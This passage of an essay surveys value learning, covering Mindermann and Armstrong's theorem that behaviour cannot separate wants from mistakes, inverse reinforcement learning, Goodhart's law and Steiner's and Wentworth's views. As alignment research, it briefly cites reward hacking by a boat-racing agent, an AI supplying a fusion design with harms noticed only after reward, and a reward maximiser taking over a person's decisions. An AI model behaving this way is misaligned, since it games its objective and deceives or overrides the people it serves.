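Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved this for an agent whose reward readings may be false in any way, and Mindermann and Armstrong applied it to people. The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. A policy that collects v under R collects −v under −R, so its regrets under R and −R add up to the difference in value between the best and worst policies for R. At least one of the regrets must therefore be at least half that difference. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar theorem, with an example that doesn't need a coin toss. If there are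 two states and the true reward function might favour either, the best an agent can do is alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value. In Nadia's case, the assistant would supply cigarettes every other evening.

These worst-case results apply to an agent with no reason to think any reward function is more likely than its opposite, so real systems may do better.

An assistant also needs the split to recognise manipulation. Suppose an advertisement gets Nadia to smoke more. If she is a rational smoker, it may have given her useful information about a brand she enjoys, but if she values her health, it exploited a weakness. Mindermann and Armstrong propose that an agent overrides a person's reward function when the agent puts them in a situation where they act very badly by the standard of that function. They point out that a machine that simply maximises the reward function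 R of an imperfectly rational person has a reason to take over that person's decisions, since a perfectly rational substitute would collect more reward. They acknowledge that their formalism does not represent a person's right to make their own mistakes.

### Does the simplest explanation win?

Scientists often face a similar problem. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of measurements, and researchers choose among them partly by preferring simple ones. An observer might hope to use the same preference for simplicity to reject the idea that Nadia is self-defeating.

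Mindermann and Armstrong make "simple" precise with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. A short program can print a million nines in a row, so they have low complexity. A million random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the digits themselves will produce them.

Take the simplest pair (p, R) that is compatible with Nadia's behaviour. Running p on R produces π. A few extra lines of code then turn π into a planner that ignores its input and add a reward function that is zero everywhere, which makes the indifferent pair. A few different lines write a reward function that gives 1 to whatever π does and add a search for the highest number, which makes the greedy pair. Adding minus signs to that makes the double negation. If K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is the length of the extra code, then

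K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

and the same holds for the other two. All three degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any account of Nadia can be.

Similarly, adding two minus signs turns a program for (p, R) into one for its mirror image, (−p, −R), and vice versa, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c. The difference might be zero, since a program that finds the lowest number in a list can be as short as one that finds the highest. Even if simplicity ruled out all three degenerate pairs, it might not distinguish what Nadia wants from its exact opposite.

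These results depend on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct account of Nadia and everything else takes pages. The complexity of an account differs between any two languages by at most a constant, but the constant can be enormous. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore call a language reasonable if it can express the few operations they use in short programs. They prove their propositions for reasonable languages and argue less formally that ordinary programming languages qualify.

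Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture, without proof, that the intended account of Nadia, the one that sensible people would endorse, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. If they are right, this is the case in which simplicity would most clearly mislead the observer. One of their arguments is about *anchoring*, where an irrelevant number affects people's judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A correct planner would have to include the exact size of this effect for each person, and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that any account of someone's biases depends on who is giving it. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and even one person's judgements can change with the order of the questions.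 Finally, they note that people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer values from behaviour.

Several people suggested other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length seems to penalise the greedy pair, because the planner runs π once for every action it considers. But a planner that recognises this kind of reward function can skip the search and run π only once. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, because each degenerate pair has one half that is trivially simple. Requiring the halves to be about equally complex rules out all three pairs, but somebody could still treat Nadia as indifferent in some situations and greedy in the others, and adjust the mixture until the halves match.

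### Would the same argument defeat physics?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected that by this reasoning, physicists couldn't learn the laws of nature either. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, with laws L and initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This equation also has degenerate solutions. The initial conditions might be an empty void and the only law "then E happens", or the initial conditions might already contain all of E and the laws might do nothing. Both are nearly as simple as the simplest pair, for the same reason as before. The true laws are complicated, and physicists have searched for them for a long time without finishing. Yet most people don't conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

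Kokotajlo also identified a gap in the argument. The shortest program for π, Nadia's behaviour, might be one that describes what she really wants and how she really plans, then applies the planning to the wants. That program would contain the intended pair. The degenerate pairs, which need π, would be slightly longer, so a search for the simplest account would find the intended pair first. Mindermann and Armstrong's proofs allow for this because they show only that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length. Their informal arguments show that the intended pair is complex, but they need to show that it is more complex than the shortest program for π. Kokotajlo didn't believe that the intended pair was the simplest, but thought that Mindermann and Armstrong hadn't ruled it out.

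This seems right as a criticism of the conjecture. Armstrong replied by comparing the accounts to compressed files. Unpacking a degenerate pair gives Nadia's behaviour. Unpacking the intended pair gives the same behaviour and also her regret, which is how far she falls short of her own aims, in every situation. The degenerate pairs contain almost no such detail, since the regret is zero everywhere for two of them and 1 at every step for the double negation. A file that contains more information should be longer, unless some simple rule generates the regret from the behaviour. Kokotajlo replied that this assumed the point in dispute. Armstrong accepted that there could be such a rule, but took people's failure to find one as evidence against it. Neither had a proof, and the conjecture is still open.

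Armstrong had a better answer to the comparison with physics. Physicists want to know what happens and what would happen if conditions were different. With unlimited data and computing power, they could learn both. The equivalent for Nadia is knowing π, which the observer knows from the start. The observer can predict what she would do if cigarettes cost twice as much or her sister moved in, without dividing π into wants and mistakes. But they still don't know whether her smoking is a mistake, and no further experiment would help them find out.

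Adding a double negation to the laws of physics would not change any predictions, or any decisions that engineers based on them. A double negation in the account of Nadia also leaves the predictions unchanged, but it reverses what a helpful assistant should do. Kokotajlo thought that a search for simple theories would find the plain version before the one with extra minus signs. That would help if the intended account were always shorter, but nothing guarantees this when "pick the lowest" is as short as "pick the highest".

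Another critic compared values to the files on a computer. A rough assumption such as "files are what you see when you open the file viewer" is enough to find them in practice. Yet an argument like Armstrong's could seem to show that computers have no files, because a complete physical simulation wouldn't identify any. The critic suggested a similarly rough assumption for people, that their actions serve their values better than most alternatives would. This would rule out the account on which Nadia is self-defeating, but not the greedy account on which she wants to do everything she does. The theorem also still holds, because the observer has added an assumption that isn't part of the behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people must share assumptions of this kind, because people constantly judge each other's wants and often agree.

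People do use simplicity when they make these judgements. Kokotajlo's example is someone who gives little to charity, gives it conspicuously, and chooses ineffective charities. We could say that they care about the poor and add a complicated excuse for each fact, or that they want to look caring. The second account is much simpler, and many of us would accept it for that reason. But the same reasoning could favour the view that Nadia likes smoking and expresses regret to win approval. Most people who know her would reject that view even if it were slightly simpler.

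### What assuming rationality buys

Most researchers who infer reward functions from behaviour assume that people plan rationally, or that they make random mistakes but make worse mistakes less often. More recent work shows how much an observer can learn with assumptions like these.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this problem in economics and machine learning. They point out that one trivial answer always fits. If an agent takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the reward function

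r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

explains its behaviour perfectly. This is a relative of the greedy pair, since it says that the agent likes each action to the extent that it tends to take it. More generally, an observer can attach any number h(s) to each state, charge the agent h(s) for leaving it, and pay the agent h(s′), discounted for the delay, for arriving in the next state s′. The charges and payments cancel out over time, so the agent behaves exactly as before. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that even unlimited data leaves this ambiguity. It matters as soon as the environment changes, because the payments may no longer cancel, and reward functions that used to predict the same behaviour may then predict different behaviour.

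An observer can remove this ambiguity by assuming that the agent is nearly rational. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching the agent in two environments is then enough to determine its rewards up to a constant, if its actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. So if Nadia were nearly rational in the required way, and we knew how she discounted the future, we could learn what she values by watching her in two suitable places. The proof doesn't help if we are unsure how rational she is.

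Just as researchers can infer what people want by assuming how they plan, they can infer what people believe by assuming what they want. One group of economists assumed that professional tennis players want to win, and used this to infer what the players believed about where to serve. Such assumptions can be very useful when they are nearly true. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. It is fairly safe to assume that most drivers are trying to take a good route to their destination, but whether Nadia smokes because smoking is best for her is the question in dispute.

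An observer may not know exactly how a person's choices depend on their rewards, so it matters how wrong the observer's model of this can be before they infer the wrong rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly how much ambiguity about the rewards remains under several popular models of behaviour, and which errors in the model do no harm. It concludes that researchers will never realistically eliminate either the ambiguity or the errors outside very narrow domains.

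People may also still be finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied what an observer can learn from someone who is improving with practice. Suppose Nadia is trying different ways to relax in the evening, and we know only that her average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer who always guesses that she prefers whatever she did last will eventually do nearly as well as she does. But no method can guarantee learning how much she prefers her favourite to the rest. If she ends up taking a walk almost every evening, we can't tell whether she would much mind having a bath instead. The observer can learn more if Nadia's choices settle into a pattern where she takes better options exponentially more often. How often she still has a bath would then show how much less she likes it than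 a walk. But the observer can learn this from her mistakes only by knowing in advance what kind of mistakes she makes.

Developers of chatbots often rely on a similar assumption. They ask people which of two answers is better, and fit a score to each answer so that larger differences in score predict more lopsided votes. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds the possibility that people don't notice everything that matters. In this model

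log odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

where the default covers habits such as favouring whichever answer comes first. Xing proves that any values at all, with any amount of attention, fit the votes if we choose the defaults to make up the difference. If we set attention to zero, the values drop out and the defaults explain everything, much like the indifferent planner. Collecting more votes doesn't help. An even split might mean that two answers are equally good, or that one contains a serious error which few people spotted.

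A method that ignores attention can also rank answers in the wrong order. In one of Xing's examples, three answers have true values of 2, 1 and 0. People easily see that the middle answer beats the worst one, but barely notice the other differences. The majority picks the better answer in every pair, yet the standard method gives the middle answer the highest score. Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site. If a single score per chatbot explained the votes, A's lead over B plus B's lead over C would equal A's lead over C. About 4.2% of the variation in the leads didn't fit this pattern, compared with about 2.5% expected from chance. The misfit is small, but it is evidence that no single score per chatbot explains the votes exactly. It doesn't show that limited attention is the cause, since combining voters with different tastes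 could have the same effect.

Stronger assumptions about attention let an economist infer much more from behaviour. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) assumes that people weigh the benefit of paying attention against its cost, and that the observable features affecting payoffs differ from those affecting that cost. Under these assumptions, an economist who knows something about what people believed beforehand can recover both their tastes and their cost of attention. Once those are known, the economist can also recover mistaken beliefs. This doesn't conflict with Xing's result, because Xing lets attention and defaults vary freely from one comparison to the next.

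*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a reward function learned from comparisons isn't a measure of welfare, or how well off somebody is, unless researchers have a reason to interpret it that way. A model may predict Nadia's purchases very well without showing whether cigarettes are good for her by her own standards.

Prediction is also harder than it looks in Mindermann and Armstrong's set-up, because a real observer never knows the whole of π. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that knows exactly how two treatments affect its current patients and always picks the better one. Doctors then want to use it for people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. The AI might have either of two internal models of the disease, which agree on everything the doctors have observed but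 favour opposite treatments for the new patients. So even someone who knows the AI's goal and knows that it is competent can't tell which treatment it will choose for them. Similarly, an observer who has never seen Nadia in a new country or with a new drug has to guess part of her policy before they can begin to split it.

### Would brain data help?

The theorem is about behaviour, so it doesn't show that people have no values. Two people could behave identically in every possible situation while different things went on in their heads, and those differences might determine what each of them wants.

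In an example from Mindermann and Armstrong, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The call is the same either way. It seems we could tell which motive she has if we could read the procedure in her head. We might find a step that estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or one that estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad.

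The procedure a person's brain follows can fix their values only if we know what its parts stand for. In a computer program, a variable named "chance of winning" probably represents the chance of winning, but neurons have no names. Somebody has to decide that one pattern of activity represents winning, and that another represents wanting to win rather than fearing or expecting it.

In some cases, even a full description of an agent's mechanism doesn't settle what it wants. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier and less formal version of the argument, describes an agent whose entire program is to keep pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then to keep pressing another. We could say that the agent wants to press the first button and the switch overrides its will, that it always wanted to press the second and the switch frees it, or that the switch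 changes what it enjoys. One commenter objected that this agent is less like a human than a thermostat is, and another asked what a retractable pen wants. These are fair objections, because the agent may be too crude to want anything, whereas a human brain predicts outcomes and compares them. Another commenter suggested that it makes sense to talk of a reward function when a system actually predicts the results of its actions and chooses the one that scores best, as a chess program does. If brains contain something like that score, scientists could look for it.

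So brain data could count against some accounts that fit Nadia's behaviour perfectly. It could show, for example, whether her regret comes from the same process that guides her other long-term plans or from one that produces polite remarks. But we would still need an assumption connecting what happens in the brain to what the person values. Wentworth and Lorell provide one when they treat reward signals as evidence about values. The theorem doesn't refute their account, because they don't rely on behaviour alone.

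They do need to know which signals to trust. Everitt and colleagues studied an agent that treats its reward readings as evidence about the true reward, as Wentworth and Lorell think people do. Even when only a few readings are false, the agent can do almost as badly as possible if it has no way to learn which ones. It may do better if it can also learn about one situation while in another, as Nadia does when she thinks at breakfast about her evening cigarette. But without some limit on the errors, the original problem returns, because the agent can't distinguish readings that are all correct from readings that are all consistently wrong. If Nadia's morning and evening feelings conflict, more recordings of both won't show which to believe.

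## The case that there is no single set of values to find

The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner argues in *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five essays from 2021, that no assumption for interpreting brain data is uniquely right. Several sets of values can be acceptable readings of one person, so an AI that serves people has to do so without a correct set to aim at. His argument challenges those who accept that brain data needs an interpretive assumption but believe that Nadia's values are a fact, and hope that scientists will find the right assumption.

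### Choices that a brain scan doesn't settle

Steiner points out that a human being is a collection of atoms, and nobody will find a list of values inside the skull. An observer who wants to extract values from those atoms has to make several choices. One is which atoms count as part of the person. Nadia's brain clearly counts, but the nicotine in her blood and the note on her fridge reminding her not to smoke are harder to classify. The observer also has to choose how to infer her wants from the chosen atoms, what to do when she says different things at different times, and how to extend her wants to situations she has never faced.

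These choices change the answer. An observer who counts only what Nadia says after a night's sleep will conclude that she values stopping. One who gives every hour equal weight may conclude that she also values the relief. Steiner thinks that even knowing the exact state of her brain would not settle such choices.

Steiner compares the search for true values to a search for the true fraction for π. The number 3 is easy to remember, 22/7 is more accurate, and 355/113 is more accurate still. Which is best depends on how someone trades simplicity against accuracy. In this comparison, π corresponds to Nadia as a physical system, and her values correspond to the fractions, because wants appear only in a simplified description of her. A defender of discoverable values could reply that all three fractions approximate a definite number, but in Steiner's comparison that definite number represents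 the physical system rather than her values.

Steiner accepts only some descriptions of a person's preferences. He calls a preference *competent* if treating the person as an agent who has it helps predict what they do across a wide range of situations. Suppose a man says he prefers two bananas to one. If his answer depends on the wording of the question, or on which argument about bananas he read first, the preference isn't competent, however sincerely he states it. Steiner suggests scoring a model of a person by the bits of information it saves in predicting their behavior, minus the bits needed to state the model.

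Steiner compares each preference to the ideal gas law, which describes gases well under ordinary conditions and isn't meant to explain everything else. A person may have thousands of overlapping regularities like this, and nothing guarantees that they form one consistent ranking. Wentworth and Lorell propose a similar test, in which a good valuation shortens the description of someone's reward signals, but they look for one valuation that covers the whole record of those signals.

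Steiner's test also needs a restriction. The most accurate model of Nadia would be a simulation of her atoms, and if we asked what that system wants, the answer might be that it wants to obey the laws of physics. Steiner therefore considers only "agent-shaped" models, and prefers those that allow for human limits. Some physically possible sequence of actions by Steiner would cure cancer, but his failure to perform it doesn't show that he favours cancer. He admits that he can't yet define which models qualify and relies on common sense to identify them. Common sense therefore supplies the normative assumption that Mindermann and Armstrong proved can't be derived from behaviour.

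Even in everyday thinking, people switch between models of themselves. When Steiner says he likes dancing, he is thinking of his life as a series of activities, such as playing computer games or taking the bus. When he says he likes the taste of sugar, he is thinking of it as a series of brief sensations. An AI that combined the two models carelessly might keep him at home eating sugar and never let him dance. Steiner is sure this would be wrong, but he thinks either of two explanations will do. The AI may have weighed two preferences badly, or it may have ignored a further preference that appears only in a more detailed model of his days.

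### Why a want brings a world with it

Steiner also argues, in *The AI is the model*, that a person's values can't be detached from the rest of their mind. This is a separate argument, because there could be exactly one correct account of Nadia's values that nobody could separate from the rest of her mind. Steiner calls the difficulty "abstraction is contagious". Once an AI describes a cloud of atoms as Charlie, who wants to go to the gym, it also needs equally abstract notions of "go" and "gym" to state what he wants.

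He borrows the term *umwelt* from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who used it for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. A tick's umwelt consists largely of things to climb on and warm-blooded mammals, which it recognises by smell and temperature. Nadia's might include "just one cigarette", "a bad day" and "the sort of person who smokes". These don't correspond to anything in physics, but an assistant that left them out of its description of her couldn't describe what she wants.

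Wentworth reached a similar conclusion in a 2020 essay, *The Pointers Problem*. It begins with an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks the person to rank them. In one world, there is a genocide in a country that rarely makes the news. The person probably won't notice it in the pictures, and ranks that world as high as the others. When the pictures do show mass graves, usually in news reports, the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

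The AI in this story has learned to improve the person's estimate of the world when the person cares about the world itself. Wentworth represents the person as an ideal agent who chooses actions to maximise

E[u(X)]

where X stands for all the variables in the agent's own model of the world, u is the agent's utility function, and E is the expected value according to the agent's beliefs. Most of these are *latent variables*, meaning things that the agent infers and can't observe directly. People see patterns of light and infer trees, cars and each other's moods. They also care about latent variables whose values they will never learn. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out.

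Even perfectly rational behaviour leaves such a utility function unclear. Let O be everything the agent observes and A everything it does, and define a new utility function

u′(O, A) = E[u(X) | O, A]

which averages over whatever the agent can't see. An agent that maximises u′ acts exactly like one that maximises u. So somebody who wants a friend to be happy behaves just like somebody who cares only about what they themselves see and do, provided that they value each experience according to how happy the friend would probably be. Mindermann and Armstrong's ambiguity came from not knowing how rational a person is, but this one remains when everyone knows that the person is perfectly rational.

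An AI trying to help someone inherits that person's mistakes if it relies on their model of the world, but if it uses a better model of its own, the things the person cares about may not appear in it. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy, and not merely to believe that they are, when there are no ghosts for the AI to make happy.

One commenter imagined people who believe their ancestors' ghosts are still present and justify almost everything they do by those ancestors' happiness. If they found out that their ancestors were gone, they might abandon their customs, keep them for their own sake, or decide that honouring ancestors means respecting what they wanted while alive. The commenter thought an AI should learn how the people themselves would want to handle the change, rather than choose a response using a general rule for translating one picture of the world into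 another. If that is right, a correct translation depends partly on how people want others to interpret them.

Chatbot users may doubt that the problem is real. Another commenter observed that a language model controlling a robot, when asked to pass the butter, passes the butter on the table and doesn't look for other butter. Wentworth had answered an earlier version of this objection. Suppose that developers train an AI to get a person to press a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion generator. The AI may understand the request perfectly and still supply a design whose bad side effects the person will notice only after pressing the button. The developers have to get the AI to act on what the person meant as well as know it. Still, the success of language models is good evidence that a machine can learn most human concepts. It also fits Steiner's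 argument, since these systems learned what people want by absorbing a model of nearly everything people write about.

### How Wentworth and Steiner differ

Wentworth treats the pointers problem as a gap in knowledge that better theory might close. He accepts that nothing real corresponds to "ghost", but he thinks "tree" refers to a pattern that even an alien could recognise, because an observer can learn a lot about other trees by examining one. If most things people care about are like trees, a good theory of concepts would let an AI find them in its own model of the world.

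In a comment on the essay, Steiner objected that it assumes an ideal agent with one utility function and one model of the world, while real people have neither. Wentworth replied with the example of an engineer who writes a utility function into a robot's software. An observer could describe the robot as a set of circuits or as a program, and might attribute different goals to it at each level. Yet "the utility function the engineer wrote" refers to one definite thing. So the existence of many descriptions doesn't prove that "human values" has no definite referent.

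The reply is logically sound, but the robot has an author and a line of code that the phrase refers to. Steiner argues that people have no such line. Wentworth and Lorell later try to supply a substitute, but until somebody tests their account, the robot example shows only that a definite referent is possible.

Steiner and Wentworth also disagree about whether human values are as messy as they look. Steiner thinks they are, and that any rule for sorting a person's intuitions into values and biases will be messy too. Wentworth replied that many things look messy until somebody finds the right concepts, as he had learned from studying biology. The economic value of a nail, for instance, is fairly complicated, but a competitive market in which nail-makers have reputations will reliably produce valuable nails. Economists can describe such a market with clean mathematics, which they can also use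 to work out when the market will fail.

Steiner illustrated the disagreement with a record of a billion bits that a computer can compress to a hundred million. A few simple patterns might account for most of the compression, with random bits left over, as Wentworth would expect. Or most of it might come from large, tangled programs that would produce something very different if a few of their bits changed. Nobody knows which picture fits a human being, so neither Wentworth's experience of biology nor Steiner's sense of messiness settles the disagreement.

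### Goodhart's law without true values

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that when people optimise a measure of what they want, it stops being a reliable guide to the goal, even if it was one before. A test of 100 questions may be a good measure of how much pupils know until schools start teaching only those 100 answers. Some trainers gave their dolphins a fish for each piece of litter they brought from the pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard litter and tear it into smaller pieces.

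Part of the effect needs no trickery. Suppose that a measure M equals the goal G plus random error:

M = G + error

Anyone who picks the option with the highest M selects for a large error as well as a large G. If G and the error are independent and both follow the same bell curve around zero, an option that scores 10 is worth only 5 on average. The expected gap between score and worth grows as someone searches harder for high scores. The measure can also fail more severely, either because an extreme option lies far outside the conditions in which the measure and the goal went together, or because somebody raises the measure without affecting the goal, as the dolphins did.

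The law seems to show that value learning can't succeed. Let V be people's true values and U the version an AI has learned. If U differs from V at all, a powerful AI will tend to push the world towards states where U is high and V is not. Steiner calls this *Absolute Goodhart*, because it compares U with a fixed standard. Nobody can tell how close U is to V, because nobody can inspect V directly.

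Steiner proposes to replace this with *Relative Goodhart*, which compares one reasonable model of a person's values with other reasonable models. The danger is that an AI optimises one model so hard that the result is terrible according to the others. In easy cases, the two versions give the same answer. For example, OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for its score. It learned to circle endlessly, collecting the same three bonuses while crashing and catching fire, and didn't finish the race. The programmers wanted the boat to finish under every reasonable model of their values, so we can call this a failure without knowing anyone's true values.

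The relative version matters more in hard cases, where sensible models disagree. A designer can also apply it, because models can be compared with each other but not with V. In the last essay of the sequence, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner uses this view to identify further kinds of bad behaviour. An AI can interpret people in a way they object to, or resolve disagreements between models of them in a way they dislike. It can also push the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to treat people as having preferences. Judging an interpretation by people's own preferences about interpretation is self-referential, which Steiner finds acceptable.

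### Ten models and a strange meal

Steiner's main illustration is an AI that has ten models of somebody's taste in food and is looking for the best possible meal. It finds a strange one that nine models score at 2 out of 10 and the tenth scores at 1,000 out of 10. Suppose that the alternative is an ordinary meal that all ten models score at 8. The average score of the strange meal is

(9 × 2 + 1,000) / 10 = 101.8

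so an AI that goes by the average will serve it. Other rules favour the ordinary meal.

| Rule for combining the ten scores | Strange meal | Ordinary meal |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 101.8 | 8 |
| Median (the middle of the ranked scores) | 2 | 8 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 8 |
| Average minus one standard deviation | −197.6 | 8 |

In Steiner's view, the ten models are all acceptable descriptions of one physical person, and no one would ever discover that the strange meal had been worth 1,000 all along. Averaging would be reasonable if exactly one model were true and all were equally likely to be the true one, since a one-in-ten chance of a meal worth 1,000 is better than a certain 8. Steiner instead takes the score of 1,000 to show that the meal lies outside the models' *domain of validity*, the range of situations in which they broadly agree. Newton's mechanics similarly works well for cars but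 badly for objects moving at close to the speed of light.

Steiner therefore wants an AI to give more weight to pessimistic models, or to penalize options on which the models differ. Taking the median score isn't cautious enough. If nine models score a meal at 9 and the tenth scores it at −1,000, perhaps because only the tenth includes an allergy, the median is 9 and an AI using it would serve the meal. The average, −91.9, and the lowest score would both rule it out.

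A believer in true values can justify much of the same caution. If one model is right but all of them contain errors, the highest score found by a long search is probably high because of an error, and a good statistician will discount it. Steiner notes that this correction keeps an AI close to the situations it has data about. A point on one model's scale also may not be worth the same as a point on another's, and Steiner considers comparing models an unsolved problem. The main disagreement is over what could change the AI's decision. With enough evidence for the tenth model, the believer should serve the strange meal, whereas Steiner thinks evidence can't single out one model as the true one.

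Steiner's caution is hard to apply when every option is unfamiliar. One commenter pointed out that this sometimes happens, because the future differs from the past and people want advanced AI to invent new technologies. Steiner was mainly concerned with situations that an AI selects precisely because people's evaluations of them are strange, and the commenter agreed that those are dangerous. But an AI also needs some way to handle ordinary novelty, such as a new medical treatment, without refusing everything that people have never tried. Steiner proposes that the AI learn people's meta-preferences about such cases, but he lists how to do this among the problems he hasn't solved.

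### Three objections

One early reader thought Steiner had shown only that values are hard to infer. The reader compared this to history, where historians have to choose which documents to trust and how to reconcile them, yet there is a fact about what happened. The reader granted that no model of a human as an agent will be perfectly accurate, but found this too obvious to be interesting. In the reader's view, Steiner hadn't argued for the bolder claim that no such model is even close to good enough. Steiner replied that he was mainly attacking the habit of assuming that humans have a utility function and then judging an AI against it.

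This reply is a partial concession, because listing the choices observers face doesn't show that all the choices are equally good. Steiner's case depends on the further claim that complete information would still leave several good readings. The reward theorem supports that claim for behaviour alone, but for behaviour and brain data together he has a plausible argument and no proof.

Another critic thought that Steiner was describing something familiar in unfamiliar words: people's many preferences sometimes conflict, especially in unusual situations. In the trolley problem, where someone can save several people by causing one death, a person's dislike of killing conflicts with their wish to save lives. To the critic, calling this a disagreement between two models of the person seemed to add nothing. Steiner accepted that his view could be restated in terms of conflicting preferences, but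 he preferred his own wording because people tend to imagine such preferences as a couple of dozen little agents bargaining inside the head. He has in mind something like ten thousand overlapping patterns, most of which don't bargain with anything, just as different descriptions of the same thermostat don't interact.

If the translation worked everywhere, it would support the view that values are a fact, since it could be a fact that Nadia has conflicting preferences. It works for the trolley problem, where both preferences clearly belong to the person. It works less well for Nadia. On one reading, her evening craving is a weakness, and on the other, she values an hour of relief. The two readings differ on whether the craving is one of her values, and listing it as one of two conflicting preferences already assumes that it is one.

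Steiner raises the last objection against himself. Any satisfactory way of learning someone's values will treat some outcomes as better than others, so we can always describe it as if it had assigned the person a set of true values. He thinks talking about true values still changes what people do. Researchers who look for them try to eliminate ambiguity and find one simple model of humans, while he would ask whether people approve of how the AI interprets them.

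Steiner describes Armstrong's ideas as very similar to his own. Both think that human preferences are under-defined and that designers may choose a way of filling them in that seems good. But Steiner is less interested than Armstrong in building imperfect models of humans with existing tools, and more interested in new techniques that would let an AI learn the whole structure of such models. A commenter suggested that Armstrong also differs in thinking the result has to be a utility function, because an agent that maximises one will stay the same when it reflects on its own goals.

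### Values that don't rank outcomes

Other researchers doubt that a value could be an entry in a utility function. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the AI safety research centre CHAI, summarises a theory by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner in which values are influences on decisions, called *shards*, that particular situations activate. When a friend's smile triggers the brain's reward centre, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time, this produces a shard that steers the person towards friendship.

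Turner gives the example of a love of sweets, which might consist of thousands of small dispositions, such as reaching for sweets on seeing them, planning to get some when hungry, and salivating at the word "sweets". Somebody who stopped salivating at the word would still love sweets. Turner thinks it makes no sense to "maximise" such a value, because the dispositions influence choices without giving outcomes a score. Some bizarre stimulus might trigger them more strongly than a life with plenty of sweets would. He is therefore confident that nobody could scan his brain and find a formula for his values that a powerful AI could safely maximise.

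This argues against a values object, but values could still be a fact, since dispositions in a brain are as real as anything else in it. Turner's definition also doesn't specify which influences a person endorses. He describes a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. The man knows this, so he stays away from it. Turner calls the abusive influence "unendorsed", but the kindness and the abuse both influence the man's decisions, just as Nadia's craving and regret both influence hers. To say which influences an assistant should serve, we need to know how the person regards them.

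Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another alignment researcher, thinks the concept of a value is unfinished. In *Ah Motiva 2*, he calls it "promissory" because people use it in the hope that their present ideas about wanting will develop into something precise enough to specify what a powerful AI will do. Defining it strictly too early could prevent that. In a related criticism, a 2025 seminar at the Topos Institute, a research organisation, described "values" as abstractions from caring that people later mistake for fixed realities. According to the seminar slides, the abstraction is still useful for making plans and comparing options.

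Benson-Tilsen argues that a human value is spread through the whole mind. Someone who values a friend notices them across a busy street, remembers what they find funny, and has skills that work best in their company. These habits support each other, so noticing a friend who has drifted away can revive the friendship. If the person lost all of these habits, it is hard to say what would remain of the caring. Even liking blueberries depends on being able to recognise and pick them, which involves eyes and hands. He allows that this spread may be partly an accident of how humans developed, and that a trusted note that reads "this person is a good friend" could record some of the value in one place.

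He also gives an example of a value that isn't naturally a ranking of outcomes. People who value parliamentary government want a parliament to settle public questions, including ones nobody has thought of yet, but they needn't favour any particular budget or law. Somebody could work out a ranking afterwards from the parliament's decisions, as Steiner's concession implies, but to get it in advance they might have to simulate the debates. Similarly, Nadia could want to decide about smoking by talking it over with her sister and her doctor. An assistant could then know her decision tonight only by predicting how that conversation would go.

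## Defining values through people's models of each other

Nadia's sister and her doctor would both say that she wants to stop smoking and keeps failing, though they have only seen her behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong proved that behaviour alone can't distinguish wants from mistakes. Stuart Armstrong thinks people can still make such judgements because they bring assumptions that nearly everybody shares, and he proposes to build an account of human values from those assumptions. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he calls the problem of learning values "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

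### The preference stance

Somebody predicting a planet's path treats the planet as matter obeying the laws of physics, which Dennett calls the physical stance. Somebody predicting a Go program's next move does better with the intentional stance, by asking what a player who wanted to win would do. Armstrong adds a *preference stance*, in which the observer treats something as having preferences but doesn't assume that it pursues them well. He admits that the intentional stance already leaves room for a lot of irrationality, so the two differ mainly in purpose. People take the intentional stance to predict what somebody will do, and the preference stance to work out what somebody wants so that they can help. An account that predicts a person's actions perfectly can still be useless for working out what that person wants.

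In everyday life, thinking about what people want does help us predict what they will do. Armstrong attributes this to an "empathy machine", an evolved ability to model something as if it were human. Our ancestors applied it to the weather and concluded that gods were behind it, but it works much better on other people. Armstrong suspects that this is because our goals, our ideas about our goals and our expectations of how people behave all evolved together, so a good guess about somebody's goals also helps in predicting their behavior.

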